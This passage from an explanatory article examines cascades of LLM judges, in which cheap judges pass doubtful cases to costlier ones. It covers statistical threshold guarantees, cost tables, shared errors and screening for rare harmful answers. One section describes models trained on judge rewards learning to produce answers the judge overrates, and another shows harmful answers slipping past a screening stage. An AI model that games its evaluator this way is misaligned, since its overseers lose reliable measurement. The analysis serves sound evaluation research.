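Simulated annotators remove most of the overconfidence but are still only moderately good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues gave the example pairs random labels, GPT-4's calibration error still fell to 0.113.

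### A threshold with a guarantee

The designer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with the human majority. The aim is a threshold λ for which

P(verdict matches the human majority | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Jung and colleagues look for this threshold with 500 human-labelled pairs, called the calibration set. An unusually easy sample could mislead them, so they accept a small chance δ, set at 10 per cent, that the threshold fails to meet the target. They use a method called fixed sequence testing:

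1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count the calibration pairs with at least this confidence, and the disagreements among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound, the highest true disagreement rate at which so few disagreements would still have a probability of at least δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

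In the following invented example, α is 15 per cent and δ is 10 per cent.

| Threshold | Pairs at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 12.9% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 11 | 9.2% | 13.5% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 22 | 11.0% | 14.4% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 270 | 38 | 14.1% | 17.2% | Stop |

The method gives 0.85. A designer who looked only at the observed rate would also have accepted 0.80. Jung and colleagues tested using the observed rate alone with GPT-4 on ChatArena, a set of real chatbot conversations, and this met an 85 per cent target in only 54 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their cascade, which uses the upper bound, met the target in 91 per cent.

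The risk of error is at most δ, however many thresholds the method tests. Suppose the true disagreement rate first exceeds α at 0.80 as the threshold is lowered. The method must pass the test at 0.80 before it can reach any lower threshold, so it can go wrong only by passing that test, which has a probability of at most δ.

Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge only on the pairs that earlier judges left undecided, so each judge's disagreement rate covers only the pairs that reach it, as with the stages of a face detector. Each of the three judges gets a third of δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it meets the target whenever all three judges do. A face detector, by contrast, needs a stricter target for each stage than for the whole.

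The guarantee holds only if new pairs come from the same source as the calibration set. It also covers only the average over pairs that receive a verdict, so a cascade could meet a 90 per cent target overall and still be wrong on half of the medical questions, if those were rare. Strict targets need many labels. With three judges and δ at 10 per cent, a judge needs at least 33 confident verdicts with no disagreements to certify 90 per cent agreement, and at least 339 to certify 99 per cent.

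### How many pairs reached GPT-4

Jung and colleagues report which judge supplied each accepted verdict. On ChatArena, with a target of 80 per cent agreement, the cascade gave a verdict on 79.1 per cent of pairs, and the two cheaper judges supplied 88.1 per cent of those verdicts. GPT-4's share of the verdicts understates how often it was used, because every pair left without a verdict also went through GPT-4. The next table includes those pairs. TL;DR contains summaries of forum posts, and Auto-J is a small set of chatbot comparisons that allows ties.

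| Dataset | Target agreement | Settled by the cheaper judges | Settled by GPT-4 | No verdict | Reached GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatArena | 80% | 70% | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 52% | 11% | 37% | 48% |
| TL;DR | 90% | 31% | 24% | 44% | 69% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 30% | 12% | 57% | 70% |

On TL;DR, the average pair went through about 2.5 of the three judges, whereas the average window in the Viola–Jones detector went through fewer than two of 38 stages.

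The savings also depend on how the cascade measures confidence. With one simulated annotator and a target of 80 per cent on ChatArena, Jung and colleagues put the cascade's cost at 21.5 per cent of the cost of running GPT-4 on everything. This figure counts only payments to OpenAI and looks slightly low, since the 22.4 per cent of pairs that ended without a verdict must all have reached GPT-4. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85 per cent, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, and saved money only compared with asking it five times. The four extra annotators raised coverage from 60.9 to 63.2 per cent, which hardly seems worth the expense.

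Much of the reliability comes from abstention. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8 per cent of ChatArena pairs when it had to decide them all. A cascade of only Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5 met the 80 per cent target in 91 per cent of runs, at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. It did so by leaving almost a third of the pairs undecided.

### Choosing among ten answers instead of two

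Many developers need a judge to pick the best of several answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested Jung and colleagues' method with 5, 10 and 20 candidate answers. They argue that its guarantee fails with this many candidates because higher confidence no longer reliably means a lower risk of disagreement.

A judge has to divide its probability among all the candidates. Suppose it gives its favourite of ten answers a probability of 0.40. That answer is a clear winner if the other nine have about 0.07 each, but almost tied if one rival has 0.38, and the judge's confidence is 0.40 in both cases. With more candidates, there are also more strong rivals.

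To measure the effect, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. With Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, this happened in 14 per cent of comparisons with five candidates, 24 per cent with ten and 34 per cent with 20. An uninformative confidence score would give about 50 per cent.

Their repair has two steps:

1. Rank the candidates by the judge's average probability and keep the top k. The designer picks k from calibration data so that the shortlist contains the human favourite at least 90 per cent of the time.
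2. Compare the two best candidates on the shortlist. Accept the leader if its margin exceeds a threshold set by fixed sequence testing, and otherwise abstain or escalate.

If the second step is also right at least 90 per cent of the time when the favourite is on the shortlist, the overall guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The rates multiply because the second step can't choose an answer that the first has removed, just as a re-ranker can't recover a page outside its candidate set. The 81 per cent figure assumes that shortlists with a wide margin don't miss the favourite more often than others. In the published checks, they missed it less often. With GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR, the miss rate fell from 7.1 per cent over all cases to 0.3 per cent for margins of at least 0.8.

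Within each of the two steps, the thresholds were in the wrong order in at most 8 per cent of comparisons. With GPT-OSS-120B choosing among ten summaries, the two-step method gave a verdict on 70 per cent of cases and met the target in 96.8 per cent of random splits. The best one-step version gave a verdict on 56 per cent and met the target in 76.4 per cent. With a cascade of Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, the two-step method gave a verdict on 81 per cent of cases. GPT-OSS-120B supplied 29 per cent of the cascade's verdicts, but about 42 per cent of all cases reached it, including those that ended without a verdict.

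The evidence that the original guarantee fails is weaker than the evidence that the two-step method decides more cases. Fixed sequence testing doesn't need confidence and agreement to rise together. If they don't, it should stop early and abstain more often, but still meet its target. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The one-step version's agreement averaged 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across splits. At most about one split in six could fall below 81 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the reported failure rate is almost one in four.

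Another weakness is that the labels don't come from a person choosing the best of ten answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues built the sets of ten from comparisons between two answers, and added model-written answers where there were too few. They leave ratings on a scale, such as one to five, for later work.

### Cheaper, but wrong in the same places

Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on rating scales as well as yes-or-no criteria. Their first judge, the classifier mentioned earlier, is a commercial "decision model" called Jev. They compared it with three fast, lower-priced LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks. Jev made all the judgments for about six cents, and the LLMs cost 29, 325 and 66 times as much, respectively.

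They then used the recorded verdicts to calculate what a cascade would have done if it accepted Jev's confident answers and escalated the rest. They chose each threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half. In the table below, the third column compares the cascade with the most accurate single judge, which could be Jev itself. The last column gives the cost of a cascade tuned to match the best LLM judge, as a share of that judge's cost.

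| Text judged | Accuracy of best single judge | Cascade's difference (points) | Cost of matching the best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| Health chatbot replies | 79.6% | +1.5 | 15.6% |
| Learner essays | 29.8% | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| Single dialogue turns | 70.7% | −7.3 | 45.5% |
| Whole dialogues | 59.7% | −0.9 | 77.9% |
| Assistant replies | 54.3% | −0.9 | 35.6% |
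| Long answers to questions | 71.5% | +0.6 | 39.0% |
| Replies in topical chats | 70.6% | −0.7 | 47.5% |
| Replies in personal chats | 74.6% | +0.8 | 31.3% |

The cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets, but it beat the best single judge on only three, and never by more than 1.5 points. Choosing thresholds on the test data, which overstates performance, raised the largest gain to 2.0 points. The cascade did much worse than the best judge on dialogue turns because that judge was Jev rating each reply on a scale, while the cascade used Jev's choice among labels.

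To find out why the gains were small, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with rating scales. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on those errors, and 242 repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about half as many repeats. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated almost as many. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had the same problem to a lesser degree, with 218 repeats out of 252.

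Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, with the same first judge and a much stronger second one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They fixed the threshold before testing the cascade on 1,610 new pairs. The cascade escalated 31 per cent of the pairs, cost 41 per cent as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and was 0.9 points more accurate.

The two results are compatible because Li, Miao and colleagues compare the cascade with its own second judge, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with the best judge available. GPT-6 was the most expensive judge that Li, Miao and colleagues tested, but not the most accurate overall. On a larger set of 4,850 judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price. A developer who wants higher accuracy should therefore compare single judges before building a cascade.

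### Rare positives, exit rules and cost

The next table compares the three settings. The shares for judges come from the tests by Jung and colleagues and by Li, Miao and colleagues.

| | Face detection | Web search | Judges comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class | Faces | Relevant pages | None |
| What an early stage settles | Rejections | Rejections | Confident verdicts of either kind |
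| Share that reaches the last stage | Well under 1% | A few dozen pages per query | 25% to 74% |
| Human labels | Rarely disputed | Sometimes disputed | Often disputed |
| Do the inputs adapt to the test? | Rarely | Yes, as web spam | They can |

Face detection suggests that a cascade saves the most when few cases need the last stage, and the judge experiments confirm this. Li, Miao and colleagues' cascade escalated 25 per cent of pairs on a benchmark of ordinary preferences. It escalated 74 per cent on two new sets of problems with objectively correct answers, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. On those problems, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but cut the cost by only a quarter.

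A related experiment, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), uses agreement instead of a confidence score to decide when to escalate. Two cheap models answer a question, and a panel of four takes over only if they disagree. The system averaged 2.1 to 2.2 model calls per question on two sets of easier mathematics problems, and 3.2 to 3.4 on harder mathematics and science questions. The models were answering questions, not grading, but the escalation rule works the same way.

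The cost formula also holds for judge cascades, with one correction. Jev costs 1/277 as much as GPT-6, so a cascade of the two saves money if it escalates fewer than 99.6 per cent of pairs. The escalation rate therefore determines nearly all of the saving. At an escalation rate of 74 per cent, even a free first judge could save only 26 per cent, close to the quarter that Li, Miao and colleagues measured. At 31 per cent, the formula predicts a saving of about 69 per cent, but they measured 59 per cent. GPT-6 probably needed more reasoning for escalated pairs than for the average pair, so the formula should use the last judge's cost on the cases that reach it.

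A cheap judge can still be too inaccurate to help. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a first judge that does little better than chance escalates 90 to 100 per cent of cases, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Knowing which verdicts are wrong

Viola and Jones could easily build a fast first stage that almost never misses a face. In the judge experiments, cheap judges were less reliable at flagging their own mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the AUROC of Jev's confidence was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven sets with rating scales. On learner essays it was 0.49, no better than chance, which explains why the cascade saved almost nothing there. Li, Miao and colleagues measured an AUROC of up to 0.84 on pairs of answers in similar styles.

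The following table shows how such scores affect a cascade, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the confidence | Right verdicts escalated to catch 80% of errors | Right verdicts escalated to catch 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 54% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 17% |

At an AUROC of 0.70, a judge cascade has to escalate nearly every case to catch nearly all the errors. Viola and Jones's 200-feature classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.97, judging by its published error rates. Its task was easier, because a face classifier only has to separate faces from other patterns, while a judge has to recognize the cases where its own evidence is misleading.

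Another lesson from the precedents is to set thresholds on labelled cases with some allowance for chance, and the judge experiments support this. When Li, Miao and colleagues set their threshold from the observed result on about 100 labelled examples, their cascade had a 45 per cent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a cautious statistical bound instead, similar in purpose to that of Jung and colleagues, reduced the risk to about 5 per cent.

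### When people disagree about the right answer

People nearly always agree on where the faces are in a photograph, but they often disagree about which of two summaries is better, so some of a judge's apparent errors are cases on which people themselves disagree. Face detection offers little guidance on such cases.

Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90 per cent of people sided with the majority on pairs where the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 82 per cent on pairs where it abstained. The length of the answers and their overlap in wording made no significant difference. The cascade therefore tended to abstain, as one would want, on pairs that people also found harder to agree on.

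Confident errors can also come from disputed cases. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. A stronger judge can't settle a difference in taste, so escalating such cases may cost money without making the verdict more correct.

Escalation is more useful when someone can check the answer. Li, Miao and colleagues asked people to review 69 disputed items from a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding problems, without telling them which judge had given which verdict. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 items and with Jev on one. A developer could first have several people label a small sample to learn how many disagreements a better judge could resolve.

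### Overlapping errors and earlier evidence

Both precedents suggest that a second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The judge experiments confirm this lesson more strongly than any other. Jev's different design didn't prevent shared errors, just as different training examples didn't prevent them in the vote among three face detectors. Shared errors were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which a cascade accepts without using the second stage.

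The remedy in face detection was to train each stage on the false positives of the earlier ones. The judge experiments haven't tested this, since all of them combined ready-made models. But Rao and Callison-Burch recommend designing future decision models to get right what LLM judges get wrong.

Studies of judge cascades haven't tested whether a later judge should use an earlier judge's score, as a soft cascade does. In these cascades, the second judge starts again from the original answers. The closest evidence is discouraging, since when Rao and Callison-Burch pooled the verdicts of several judges into a jury, the jury was never significantly more accurate than its best judge. But pooling verdicts discards the confidence scores, which helped the re-rankers in recommender systems.

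### Answers that adapt to the judge

Website owners change their pages to rank higher because they profit from visitors, whereas a brick wall doesn't change to look more like a face. Some owners fill a page with popular search words, hide extra text from readers or set up groups of sites that link to one another. Search engineers call this web spam.

In the earlier search for a wasp sting treatment, the best page had a BM25 score of 15.1. A worthless page of average length that uses "wasp", "sting" and "treatment" five times each would score 28.6. BM25 limits how much repetition can raise a score, but five uses are already enough to outrank the best page. If a thousand such spam pages fill the candidate set, the best page never reaches the re-ranker, even if the re-ranker would detect every spam page.

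A judge cascade with a fixed budget for human review has the same weakness. If the first judge rates many harmless answers as suspicious, they can crowd out the few that a person ought to see. A confidence threshold without a budget avoids the crowding, but people then have more answers to review.

AI outputs can also adapt to a judge without anyone intending to deceive it. Rao and Callison-Burch note that developers use LLM judges' verdicts as training rewards. A model trained this way produces more of whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that the judge overrates. Human labels collected before the training then don't represent the new answers, so the guarantee of Jung and colleagues would no longer apply.

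The experiments have tested only milder changes. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from another. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90 per cent of runs, although at the 85 per cent target its coverage was 55 per cent instead of 63. Li, Miao and colleagues tested Jev on pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written. Jev trailed GPT-6 by 13.5 points, and the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Those answers did not come from a model trained against Jev, so the effect of sustained training could be larger. No experiment has tested whether a cascade's thresholds would still hold after such training. A careful developer would at least label a fresh random sample after each round.

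### Screening for rare harmful answers

Screening answers for rare harmful content, unlike grading, works much like face detection, because only the answers that seem clearly harmless leave early. Suppose 100 of a million answers are harmful. A first judge that costs a hundredth as much as the second flags 95 per cent of the harmful answers and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The second judge then examines 10,094 answers, and the cascade costs about 2 per cent as much as running the second judge on everything. None of the grading cascades described here saves nearly as much. But the second judge never examines the five harmful answers that the first judge cleared, so it cannot catch them.

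The judge experiments described so far all concern grading, so they don't test these lessons for screening. Their results do suggest that the first judge's score may separate harmful from harmless answers much less cleanly than rectangle features separate faces from walls.

Fixed sequence testing could in principle set the screening threshold too. The designer would start by flagging everything, then gradually flag fewer answers and stop before the upper bound on the share of harmful answers missed exceeds the limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the first judge misses at most 1 per cent of harmful answers, it would have to flag 299 known harmful answers without missing one. At one harmful answer in 10,000, finding 299 by random sampling would mean reading about three million answers. The designer would more likely collect examples from user reports or write them. These examples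 may be easier to recognize than the harmful answers the first judge misses, in which case the guarantee would not hold for real traffic.
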